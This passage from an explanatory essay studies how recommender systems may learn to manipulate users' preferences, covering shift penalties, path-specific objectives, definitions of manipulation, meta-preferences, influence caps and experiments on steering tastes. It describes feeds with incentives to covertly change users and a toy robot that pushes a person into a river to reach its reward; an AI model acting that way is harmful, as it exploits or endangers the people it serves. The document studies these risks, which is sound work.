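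Now suppose the new interest is more intense, so each climbing video after the third is worth 4 points instead of 3. Climbing then scores 32.5 + 15 + 15 = 62.5 and wins again. The penalty lowers the score for changing people, but a strong enough conversion can outweigh it. Raising the penalty would stop this conversion but also block more of the mild changes that people might welcome.

The method also measures change only through the items that users choose. If a feed made a voter more partisan but then showed only cat videos, which the voter liked just as much before, the three scores would agree and the penalty would be zero. The calculation depends, too, on an assumed rule for how preferences produce choices. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates held up under some error in this rule, but they tested only artificial users and warn that real people's preferences are likely to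 change in more complicated ways.

### Taking preferences out of the calculation

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down which preferences users ought to have, so they instead try to remove any incentive the system has to change them. They call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

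The method builds on a test from Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. A system making a single decision can have an incentive to control something only if the decision affects that thing and that thing affects the system's score. In their example, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects the results, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer can't have an incentive to control it.

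A recommendation in a feed can lead to clicks along several paths. It can prompt a click directly. It can also change the user's preferences, so a video shown today may affect what the user clicks next month. And it can build loyalty, since people who get good recommendations come back more often. A path-specific objective counts only some of these paths. The designers mark preferences as delicate and leave the other paths in place. To score a possible recommendation, the system then calculates what would follow if the user's preferences developed as they would have under some default, whatever the system actually shows.

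Farquhar and colleagues suggest several defaults. Designers can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold preferences where they are. With the last option, the ten climbing videos score only 15 points for the cooking fan's feed, because the calculation leaves out the interest they would create. Cooking videos score 20, so the system has no incentive to create that interest. If a friend gets the fan interested in climbing, the system can still detect the new interest and recommend climbing videos.

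A toy example in the same paper shows the difference. A robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point, and the short way earns 10 but is blocked by a person standing beside a river. A robot with an ordinary objective pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. A robot with the path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so it takes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, this robot takes the short way, because the path is clear.

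To test the idea on recommendations, Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger and colleagues' news simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, with population-based selection every ten steps, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. All three defaults reduced the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, while loyalty changed about as much as before. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time. Krueger and colleagues had proposed another remedy, which moves each system to a different group of users at every step so that it can't benefit from changes it has made. In the rerun, this slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it.

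Preferences still drifted under the path-specific objectives. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so accurate recommendations reinforced their existing tastes, and even a completely random feed caused some drift. The method removes an incentive to change people but does not prevent changes that happen as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user whose present world view makes them most interested in content that would also radicalise them. The feed would serve that content without any incentive to radicalise anyone. Because it responds to current preferences, it would then serve the more extreme tastes it had accidentally helped create.

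This makes the method safe only where side effects are likely to be harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They hypothesize that political preferences might meet it, because such preferences already withstand pressure from many directions.

Allowing a recommender to influence loyalty is a problem because the simulation measures loyalty by how often a type of user turns up, and a compulsive habit would raise that figure as surely as good service would. A feed could also change its audience without changing anyone's mind. Krueger and colleagues describe an outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. This change registers as an improvement in the recommender's performance. Marking individual preferences as delicate wouldn't prevent the change, which might make conversation on the platform more partisan.

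The method is also hard to apply. Designers must draw a credible map of causes, observe or estimate what is in users' minds, and make an ethical decision about which parts are delicate. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method needs, so designers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions.

The two remedies suit different concerns. A shift penalty can discourage side effects as well as rewarded changes, but it treats a hobby that someone comes to love as a possible harm. A path-specific objective leaves room for people to change through good arguments or new friends, but it also allows harmful side effects. Krueger and colleagues consider this room for change a reason to prefer removing incentives over rewarding a system for keeping people as they are.

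### Whether deployed feeds do this

The main objection to this work is that it provides little evidence about feeds in actual use. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence recommenders have on preferences in practice. In 2024 they still considered it an open question whether real systems trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies.

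Part of the dispute is about how far ahead deployed systems plan. X's published ranking adds up predicted reactions to one post at a time, which seems too short-sighted for a sustained effort to change the user. But Kasirzadeh and Evans report that major platforms, including Facebook, have begun to integrate reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta, as well as a 2023 paper on training a very large short-video service to keep its users coming back. Thorburn and colleagues found that some platforms also take a formula that scores one post at a time and tune its weights to a long-run measure.

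A long horizon would still not be enough for a system to learn to change its users. The system also has to detect that a post shown in March led to more clicks in May, among thousands of other posts and everything else that happened to the user in between. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that a system may fail to pursue an incentive because the effect is too hard to learn or because simpler ways of raising the score dominate. A feed can gain more easily from better predictions or fresher posts, so it might never learn to change anybody's politics, even if doing so would also raise its score. This is a good reason to doubt the more dramatic versions of Russell's claim, but a weaker reason to doubt broad and frequent effects, such as making people more attached to whatever they already watch, because a system can learn those from millions of users at once.

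Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender can raise its engagement score by predicting users better or by making users easier to predict, and the score looks the same either way. A platform could distinguish the two by randomly assigning users to a feed trained for their next response or one trained for long-run engagement, and asking both groups about their interests and political views before and after. If the long-run feed got more clicks but preferences changed similarly in both groups, better prediction would be the likelier explanation. If preferences changed more in the long-run group, and the extra clicks came mainly from the people whose preferences had changed, that would be evidence that training rewards changing users, as the simulations predict.

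## Which changes of preference are legitimate

Even if an experiment showed that a feed had led a cook to love climbing, it would still be unclear whether the cook had been wronged. Philosophers and computer scientists have judged such changes by how the influence works on the person, whether the person endorses the change, how the new preference forms, and how large the change is.

Bob's case shows why such a test is needed. He rejects conspiracy content before exposure and wants it afterward, so no policy is best by both evaluations. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. They argue that any formal rule for picking a policy in such a case already contains an ethical choice about which of Bob's evaluations should count. That choice has to be justified by reasons outside the rule.

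### Hidden influence and exploited weaknesses

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by finding and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. It can cost people money, but they consider the damage to autonomy more serious. People who don't notice an attempt at influence can't weigh it, argue with it or choose to ignore it, and they may act on another party's reasons believing them to be their own.

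On this view, a feed can manipulate people for their own good. If it secretly shows heavy drinkers stories about liver disease until they cut down, they end up healthier, but the decision was only partly theirs.

Brown recounts an example from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. According to a leaked Facebook strategy document, the company could tell from posts, pictures and other activity when young people felt stressed, anxious or like a failure. An advertiser with that information could reach them when they were least able to resist. Facebook has denied using the information this way.

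The same distinction applies to hobbies. A feed that detects the cook's recent breakup and then shows groups of climbers laughing together probably exploits a weakness, while one that shows a climbing video because similar users enjoyed it does not, even if the cook takes up climbing in both cases.

Researchers still use hidden influence as a working definition of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that points out manipulative tactics to people talking with an AI system, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user can't see. Under this definition, the aim can be hidden as well as the steering. For example, a platform might announce that it promotes outdoor sports but not disclose that an equipment maker is paying for the posts.

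*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and finds that they draw on four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm, each of which causes difficulties.

A system with an incentive to influence people may never do so, and a system with random settings could manipulate someone by accident without having that incentive, though this is extremely unlikely.

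Requiring intent excludes such accidents. For Carroll, Chan and colleagues, a system intends a behavior if its conduct makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behavior serves some objective. They stress that intent in this sense doesn't imply that the system has a mind or relieve its designers of responsibility. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but one test they discuss is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. For example, engineers could retrain a feed on a simulated cook whose tastes never change. If the retrained feed dropped the climbing videos, the original had been showing them for their effect on the cook's tastes.

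A definition of manipulation that requires harm would exclude influence that seems manipulative but does good. For example, making people organ donors by default increases registrations because many never get around to changing it. Critics reply that the default still bypasses people's judgment, which may itself be a harm. Requiring harm also means deciding first which changes are harmful, which is the question the definition was supposed to help answer.

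Some researchers avoid this problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that, under this definition, a program manipulates every pupil when it puts maths exercises in the best order for learning. A user can also ask a recommender to help them become more interested in maths, and it would be odd to call the result manipulation.

Covertness is a better test than falsehood when every statement is true. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes. A travel feed could likewise push people away from the famous city by showing accurate reports of pickpockets there and none from anywhere else. A rule against false posts would allow this, but travellers would get a distorted picture without knowing that the reports were selected to create it.

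It is hard to say what people must know for an influence to count as open. Most users know that software selects their posts, but few know the weights or the training objective, and even engineers don't fully understand what a large model has learned. If people must know all of this, almost every feed manipulates almost everyone, but if they only need to know that a recommender exists, hardly any feed does.

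A more useful standard is whether the influence depends on a false assumption that people reasonably make. Smokers who see a diseased lung on a cigarette packet understand roughly why it is there, even if they know nothing about the psychology of disgust. But they would feel deceived if they learned that a maker of nicotine pouches had secretly paid for the picture. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum take a similar view.

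### Whether open steering can still be wrong

If manipulation has to be hidden, a platform can avoid the charge by publishing what it does. Carroll, Chan and colleagues leave little room for the idea of open manipulation, because they argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't.

These two categories don't cover every case. The same paper also cites a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and plenty of open pressure doesn't go that far. One of its examples is a recommender that draws people into a long video series and relies on the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to carry on because of the time already spent. A viewer might recognise the trick, resent it and watch the next episode anyway. This isn't coercion in that sense, because the viewer can still close the app, and it isn't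 persuasion either, because the viewer hasn't assented.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) follows *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2022) and concludes that manipulation can succeed with people who are aware of it and understand how it works.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that a person who sees a temptation and gives in has acted for a bad reason but still made their own decision. This is convincing when a friend offers another drink, but less so when an app makes offers dozens of times a day and adjusts each one to what worked before.

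There is evidence that knowing about a pull isn't always enough to resist it. Brown describes an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. The economists didn't pay anyone to use the limits, but 78% of participants set binding ones and kept them into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who didn't know they were using their phones too much would have had no reason to set a limit. But the experiment measured time spent on phones, so it doesn't establish that feeds can openly change what people like.

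*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define manipulation, treats covertness as a good indicator of manipulation, though one that can mislead in particular cases. Disclosure is therefore worth requiring, but it can't make every kind of steering acceptable. If a platform tells its users that it ranks posts to help party A, they know about the steering, but citizens who don't use the platform still have no say in it. Benn and Lazar see the main problem with automated influence as a crisis of legitimacy, and argue that objections to the wider structure have more force than objections to particular interactions.

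Steering can be wrong even if it fails. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish having the capacities of an autonomous person from having the right to be treated as one. A website built to mislead its visitors violates that right even for experienced visitors who notice the deception and decide for themselves.

This distinction matters because feeds may have less power over people than critics assume. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* rejects the common argument that users have little or no control over such influence, drawing on research into attention and evidence about targeted advertising. If that is right, much attempted manipulation fails. The attempt can still wrong the user, but a suspicious-looking feed has not necessarily changed its users' preferences.

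### What people want to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting to be free of that craving. An addict who smokes while wishing the craving away acts on a desire he doesn't endorse, and Frankfurt describes him as a bystander to the forces that move him. If a desire is someone's own only when they endorse it, a feed may strengthen the desires people endorse but should leave the others alone.

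Ashton and Franklin apply this idea to recommenders. They call a preference about one's own preferences a "meta-preference". People can like or dislike any of their preferences. A person may enjoy outrage clips but wish they didn't, which is a guilty pleasure. Another may hate exercise and regret hating it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out on good food.

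If someone wants to lose a dislike, a system that protects it traps them in a preference they don't want. Ashton and Franklin find shift penalties and path-specific objectives unsatisfactory because neither takes account of whether people want to change. They think causal analysis alone can't separate legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones, so a recommender also has to learn what users think of their own preferences.

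People also care about how their preferences are changed. The cook might be glad to get interested in climbing through good videos but object to posts timed to moments of loneliness. Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it should ask for that person's consent before showing it. They compare this to film classifications, which tell viewers what a film contains so they can avoid reactions they don't want. But someone can warn you about violence in a film just by having watched it, while warning you that a feed will probably make you more partisan requires a reliable forecast of your future opinions.

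Brown argues that current feeds frustrate second-order desires by design, because clicks and viewing time reveal little about them. This is slightly too strong. A feed that can't detect these desires will ignore them, but it will frustrate them only where they conflict with what people click on. Recipe videos don't frustrate the desires of a cook who likes them and is happy to like them. Such conflicts are probably common with clickbait and late-night scrolling but rare with recipes.

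Brown also thinks feeds can help people discover what they want. He cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist labelled "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on algorithms to learn what is in their minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that House didn't defer to the software, because she herself answered the question its recommendations had prompted.

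People can also change because they misunderstand why a system recommended something, however. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and cuts back contact with her relatives. In fact, the system selected the posts because of her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices, including what "users like you" means. The explanation would have helped Farah even though the posts themselves were harmless.

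House's experience also shows a limit of consent. A recommender that played only what she asked for would probably never have suggested that playlist. Brown acknowledges this tension between giving users control and helping them learn about themselves. The same limit applies to a cook who has never thought about climbing and so has no meta-preference about it yet for the feed to consult.

### When the change produces its own approval

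Asking people afterward whether they are happy with a change in their preferences may not show whether it was legitimate, because a feed that can change what people want may also change how they judge the result. The cook who now climbs every weekend is happy with the change, but so is Bob once the conspiracy content has converted him.

L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein examined this difficulty in a 2019 paper on nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented that influence what people choose. Defenders of nudges often say that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein point out that this standard gives no clear answer when the nudge changes the preferences people judge by. People nudged toward one way of life may come to prefer it, even though they would have come to prefer the alternative just as much if they had been nudged toward that.

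*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes constraints for AI systems that influence people's preferences, and it runs into the same difficulty. One constraint, reflective endorsement, allows a policy only if the person's dissatisfaction with everything that happened, judged by their preferences at the end, stays below a set limit. A converted Bob has no complaints, so the more thorough the conversion, the more easily it passes. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time. That would rule out enthusiasms that people soon regret, but not a lasting conversion.

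In a well-known philosophical example by Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working philosopher and her colleague Beth is more relaxed. Brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now endorses her long hours as wholeheartedly as Ann does, but most people feel that something has gone wrong in Beth's case. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that philosophers who define autonomy by endorsement usually accept the uncomfortable conclusion that such manipulated people are autonomous.

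Asking for consent in advance is safer, but Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could get around this too by changing the meta-preferences first. A feed might spend months showing a voter flattering portraits of people who reject official sources. Once the voter wanted to be like them, the feed could ask permission to show conspiracy videos and get sincere consent.

Ashton and Franklin don't know how easily a recommender could change someone's meta-preferences, but they think these are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness can change their deeper concerns. A recommender is therefore unlikely to change meta-preferences quickly, but someone may use the same feed for ten years, which might be long enough.

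People also adjust their preferences to what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive and distrusted them because they form without the person's awareness, unlike preferences that someone deliberately cultivates. If a travel feed never shows a user anywhere farther than the nearest beach, the user may become content with that beach. The contentment is real, but it is poor evidence that the feed serves the user well.

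Donald Bruckner defended many adaptive preferences in a 2009 article. A runner with ruined knees who comes to love swimming has adapted to having fewer options, but it would be strange to call the new love irrational. Bruckner distinguishes preferences like this from sour grapes by whether the person endorses them on reflection.

That works well for the runner, because whatever ruined the runner's knees didn't benefit from the runner's later opinion. A platform that narrows what people see may also influence whether they endorse the result, so their endorsement isn't enough to show that the change was legitimate. Requiring approval both before and after the change would help, but it would rule out changes that people couldn't have appreciated in advance. House, for example, might have failed that test.

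### How the new preference forms

Nora Ammann, in a 2023 series of essays on what she calls the value change problem, argues that whether a change in someone's values is legitimate depends on how it happens. She considers a change illegitimate when it undermines the person's ability to determine for themselves how their values develop. It therefore matters whether the person could, for example, ask questions, compare alternatives or back out along the way.

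Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) describes such a process. A student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music doesn't love it yet, and can't fully explain why it is worth loving, because learning why is part of the purpose of the class. Callard argues that the student still acts for a reason, which the student only partly understands and expects to understand better later.

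Some legitimate changes of preference cannot be justified by a person's earlier or later approval alone. An aspiring climber who goes to the gym every Saturday, still bored and slightly scared, is trying to develop a taste she doesn't yet have, rather than simply having one imposed on her. A feed can support this work with beginners' tutorials and honest accounts of injuries.

But many good interests start without any such effort. People go climbing for the first time because a friend needs a partner, and House wasn't trying to learn anything about herself when she opened Spotify. If only changes people set out to make were legitimate, most of what anyone likes would be suspect. A more plausible version of the test depends less on how an interest began than on whether the person could then examine it and easily drop it.

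Bonicalzi and colleagues describe a related family of theories in which autonomous people understand the reasons that bear on a decision and control their actions accordingly. These theories handle brainwashing better than endorsement does, because brainwashing bypasses reasons. But under these theories it is hard to separate, without being arbitrary, the causes that undermine autonomy from the ordinary causes of anyone's behavior. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that psychologists have found that people's choices, and even traits they consider central to themselves, depend heavily on their surroundings. No one would therefore count as autonomous if autonomy required being free of outside influence.

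One practical check is whether the person keeps the preference after learning where it came from. The cook probably wouldn't mind learning that the climbing videos appeared because a gym had opened nearby. The cook might be angry to learn that a system had timed the videos to the breakup, and might then lose interest or keep climbing anyway. This check can fail for the people who need it most, since a committed conspiracy theorist may dismiss the explanation as part of the plot.

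### A cap and a budget

Platforms could also limit how much they change people's preferences, whatever the reason, which Kanwal and Tran call bounded influence. They accept that preferences naturally change, but worry about large or rapid changes driven mainly by a system.

Their constraint compares a policy π with a baseline policy π₀. In their notation, θₜ is the person's preference state at step t, E is the expected value and d is a measure of distance. The gap at step t is

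Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

A policy satisfies the constraint if the gap never exceeds a cap δ_max and the sum of the gaps over all steps stays within a budget B.

Preferences are hard to observe, so Kanwal and Tran let designers compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation instead. In an invented example with weekly steps, the cap is 5 percentage points and the budget is 30 points over ten weeks. With the baseline feed, a cook who has asked for help getting into climbing would pick a climbing video over a recipe 20% of the time throughout the ten weeks. The actual feed raises this figure by 2 points a week, to 40%.

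A voter would be 50% likely to vote for party A with the baseline feed. In the last two weeks before an election, the actual feed detects when the voter is anxious at night and shows them accurate but frightening posts about party B at those moments. The chance of a vote for party A rises to 52%.

| Person | Weekly gaps, in points | Largest gap | Sum of gaps | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
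| Cook | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 20 | 110 | No |
| Voter | 0 for eight weeks, then 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |

The limits block the change that the cook asked for and allow the one that exploits the voter. The shift in each voter is small, but that does not make it legitimate. It relies on the method that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum object to, and the shifts add up across people. Among 100,000 such voters, party A would gain about 2,000 votes, although no individual came near the cap or the budget.

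Kanwal and Tran also propose another constraint, epistemic integrity, which requires that a system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This would stop a false rumour about party B, but it might not stop accurate posts that sway the voter by frightening them at the right moment, because the voter's beliefs could remain correct.

The formula also doesn't match the paper's description of the cap as a limit on the speed of change. It caps the distance from the baseline, added up week by week. A jump of 5 points in a single week would pass even if it lasted six weeks, because it would use exactly the budget of 30. A shift of 4 points that lasted all ten weeks would add up to 40 and fail.

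Because the formula compares expected states, it can miss some large effects. Suppose a feed has an equal chance of making an undecided voter certain to vote for party A or certain to vote against it. The expected chance of voting for party A is still 50%, so the gap is zero, even though the feed influences the voter by Carroll and colleagues' Definition 6.

Limits on the amount of change still have a practical advantage, because an auditor could check them, at least roughly, without establishing what a system intended or what users endorse. They also reduce the damage when other judgments turn out to be wrong, but they don't identify which changes are good. Kanwal and Tran themselves say that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone is already heading toward addiction or violence, since keeping that person close to the baseline would preserve the harm.

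### A conspiracy theorist and a man with a trainer

Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that the influence on Bob can seem desirable if the same mathematics describes a different story. Suppose the system is a personal trainer app. Bob at first scores an afternoon on the sofa at +10 and a hard workout at −100. The workouts change him, and he then scores them at +100 and the sofa at −100. The table of rewards is the same as in the example where Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

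By the standard of hidden influence and exploited weaknesses, whether the conspiracy feed or the trainer manipulates Bob depends on details that aren't in the numbers. Most people would probably call the feed manipulative and the trainer legitimate, because they imagine that the feed works in secret while the trainer announces its purpose. But Bob might subscribe to a channel openly devoted to conspiracies, while the trainer sends its reminders when it detects that he feels ashamed of his body. In that case, the trainer would be the one manipulating him.

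Bob's objection before the change is equally strong in both stories, and so is his approval after it. But his meta-preferences may differ. Many people who hate exercise wish they enjoyed it, while few would ask to be made to believe in conspiracies whether or not they were true. If Bob had said beforehand that he wanted to like exercise, the trainer would have a permission that the conspiracy feed lacks. If he had never wanted this, his later gratitude would be as weak a justification for the trainer as his later enthusiasm is for the feed.

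The process also tends to count in the trainer's favour. Bob can notice whether he sleeps better and gets less out of breath, and he can stop for two weeks to compare. Conspiracy theories often attribute contrary evidence to the conspirators, so the more he believes them, the harder they are for him to check. A trainer that led him into compulsive exercise, so that he could no longer take a day off, would have a similar fault.

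A limit on how far Bob's evaluations move can't distinguish between the two stories, because they move equally far in both. Any cap low enough to stop the conversion would also stop the training. The limit can treat the stories differently only if it measures change against a different baseline in each. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. For someone who has signed up for training, it could be a good human trainer, whose clients also change a great deal. But that baseline is fair to Bob only if he really wanted a trainer, so anyone measuring how far the app has moved him first has to know what he wanted.

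## Steering hobbies and travel interests

Steering people's hobbies and travel seems less worrying than steering their votes, because a hobby mostly concerns the person who has it and a disappointing holiday is soon over. Whether such steering is acceptable depends partly on how much a feed can change these interests. Researchers have tried to measure this by asking people for ratings, counting what they consume, and simulating them.

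### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many services display a predicted rating beside an item, such as 4.5 stars out of 5. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether these predictions change how much people say they like something. They presented three laboratory experiments in a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, and published a journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, in 2013.

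In one of the workshop paper's experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Before the episode, some of them saw a made-up predicted rating. The average rating was 3.48 among those who saw a prediction of 4.5, 2.78 among those who saw 1.5, and 3.22 among those who saw no prediction.

Other viewers saw the prediction only after the episode, just before they rated it. Their average ratings were 3.43 and 2.88, a gap not significantly different from the one among viewers who saw the prediction earlier. A prediction shown after the episode can't have changed how much viewers enjoyed it while watching. The researchers conclude that the prediction probably acts as an anchor, a number that people stay close to when they choose their rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence that displayed predictions change the ratings people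 report, but weak evidence that they change what people enjoy.

Viewers also took the source into account. When the researchers described the system as at an early stage of development and its prediction as tentative, the averages were 3.08 and 2.83, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The other two experiments took predictions from a real recommender and raised or lowered them. Among 197 television viewers, raising predictions by 1.5 points produced ratings about half a point higher than lowering them by 1.5 points did. When 61 people rated jokes, each point added to a prediction raised the rating by about 0.35 points on average. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same team found that graphical displays distort ratings less than numbers do, but no display they tried removed the distortion.

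Distorting people's ratings can affect what they see next even if their taste doesn't change, because recommenders learn from ratings. Suppose someone would rate a joke 3, but the system displays a prediction of 4. If the prediction shifts the rating as much as it did in the joke experiment, the person gives the joke 3.35. The system then records an error of 0.65 instead of 1, so it appears more accurate than it is and may become slightly more likely to recommend similar jokes.

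### Two weeks of podcasts

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports a field experiment that measured what people did instead of what they said. It covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, these users saw a row of ten suggestions headed "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a model chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same age, gender and country.

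Personalisation raised the number of people who played at least one podcast by about 36% and the number of plays per user by about 29%. The whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast, who played about one and a half each. So a row of suggestions can get people to try something new, much as a feed might get the cook to watch a first climbing video.

Listeners in the personalised group also kept to fewer subjects. Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening by its Shannon entropy:

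h = −Σ s_c ln(s_c)

Here s_c is the share of a person's plays that belongs to category c, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who divides plays evenly between two categories scores 0.69. A split of three quarters to one quarter scores 0.56, and a single category scores 0. Among people who played any podcast, the average score was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions. Listeners also differed from one another by 6% more, on a separate measure.

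Both groups saw recommendations, so the experiment can't show how either group would have listened without them. Part of the narrowing may also come from how podcasts were categorised. Holtz and colleagues divided each play among all of a podcast's categories, so listeners who picked podcasts with fewer categories got a lower diversity score.

The researchers followed the users until mid-July. The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. During the two weeks, the personalised group had also played about 10% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as the search page, and that difference faded too. If the suggestions had given many people a lasting taste for podcasts, those people would presumably have kept looking for them.

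Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring lasting preferences, and it suggests that a brief push rarely creates them. But Spotify hid the row as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so most new listeners got something more like an introduction than two weeks of steady steering. A few people may also have become devoted listeners without it showing in the average. Holtz and colleagues say they could not measure the effect of long exposure, which is what a daily feed provides.

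### Leading a user to a chosen film

A platform can plan a series of recommendations that leads a user toward an item it has chosen in advance. Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022) designed software to do this in *Influential Recommender System*. In their example, Eric has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*, and the platform wants him to watch *The Notebook*, a romance. He would probably ignore that film if it were recommended at once, so the system first suggests *The Abyss*, *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, all directed by James Cameron. It then suggests *Titanic*, which Cameron also directed and which is a small step from *The Notebook*.

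At each step, the model picks the next item based on the user's history, the target and the items it has already suggested. It stops when it reaches the target or has made 20 suggestions. To train it, the researchers cut real viewing histories into pieces and treated the last film in each piece as the target, so the model learned what people had watched before it. The model also learns an "impressionability" score for each user, which determines how directly its suggestions move toward the target.

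Zhu and colleagues tested the design on film ratings from 6,040 people and music records from 896, with randomly chosen targets. The path reached the target for 25.9% of the film users and 14.2% of the music users. Ordinary recommenders almost never reached it, and the best existing recommender the researchers adapted to the task did so for 7.3% of the film users. In one example, a user whose last film was the action comedy *Bulletproof* would get six action films, then *Space Jam*, then three family films and comedies, and finally the obscure target, *Mille bolle blu*.

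Reaching the target means only that the system eventually recommended it. The simulation assumed that users accept every suggestion, so nobody could get bored and leave. To estimate whether interest in the target had grown, the researchers used another recommender, trained on the same kind of data, as a stand-in for the users. By its estimates, the path made users about 14 times as likely, on (geometric) average, to choose the target film next. That would raise a chance of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 735.

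The stand-in also predicted real users' choices poorly. When the researchers tested it, its top 20 guesses included the film a user chose next only 26% of the time, and the right music only 5% of the time.

A better stand-in would not solve the whole problem, because the people in these records chose their own films. Those who went from *Titanic* to *The Notebook* may have liked romances all along, in which case showing *Titanic* to Eric won't give him their taste. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with real users would be a better test. Later work has developed the method without settling whether it changes people's tastes. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) again relies on simulated users, and *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) has a large language model plan the path. The results show that software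 can plan a plausible route to a chosen item, but not that people who follow the route come to like the item.

The design also doesn't specify who picks the target. Zhu and colleagues have commercial uses in mind, such as drawing attention to promotions and new arrivals. According to *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), most earlier work doesn't clearly explain how to choose targets. That paper chooses its own targets to treat the recommended items more fairly. It also lists getting users out of a "filter bubble" of familiar content and placing advertisements effectively as benefits of guiding preferences. The same path-planning software would serve either purpose.

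### Should a feed push the cook toward climbing?

A platform could have good reasons to steer the cook toward climbing. People can't ask for an interest they have never considered. Climbing offers exercise, company and a skill that improves with practice. If the feed only repeats what the cook already likes, they may miss interests they would have enjoyed.

The obvious objection to such steering is that it is paternalistic, meaning that it redirects people's choices for their own good without their asking. Paternalism is harder to justify for hobbies than for medicine, because a doctor can often show that a drug serves a purpose the patient already has, whereas someone who cooks instead of climbing is not making a mistake. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, discuss a proposal for recommenders that would help people find satisfaction through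 deep engagement with the world. They doubt that anyone could build one, since people have not settled what a good human life is after thousands of years of reflection.

That doubt counts against a feed that tries to improve people's lives according to a plan, but much less against an occasional suggestion. A friend can propose an afternoon at the climbing gym without a theory of the good life, and the cook can say no. A feed can make the same kind of suggestion if it shows two or three climbing videos among the recipes and stops showing them when the cook skips them. Zhu and colleagues, however, propose that when a user rejects one item on the path, future versions of their system should find another that leads to the same target, and a friend who did that every day would be hard to bear.

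Platforms also have commercial motives, and differences in payment can greatly change what they recommend. *Learning Recommendations While Influencing Interests* (Meshram, Manjunath and Karamchandani, 2018) analyses a recommender that earns money whenever a user accepts a suggested website and bears a cost when the user needs many suggestions. In the paper's example, a single topic accounts for 90% of the user's interest. A specialist site covers this topic 70% of the time, and a general site 25%. If the specialist pays 400 per visit and the general site 150, one optimal strategy is to suggest the specialist 96% of the time. If the payments are swapped, the general site gets 96% of the suggestions.

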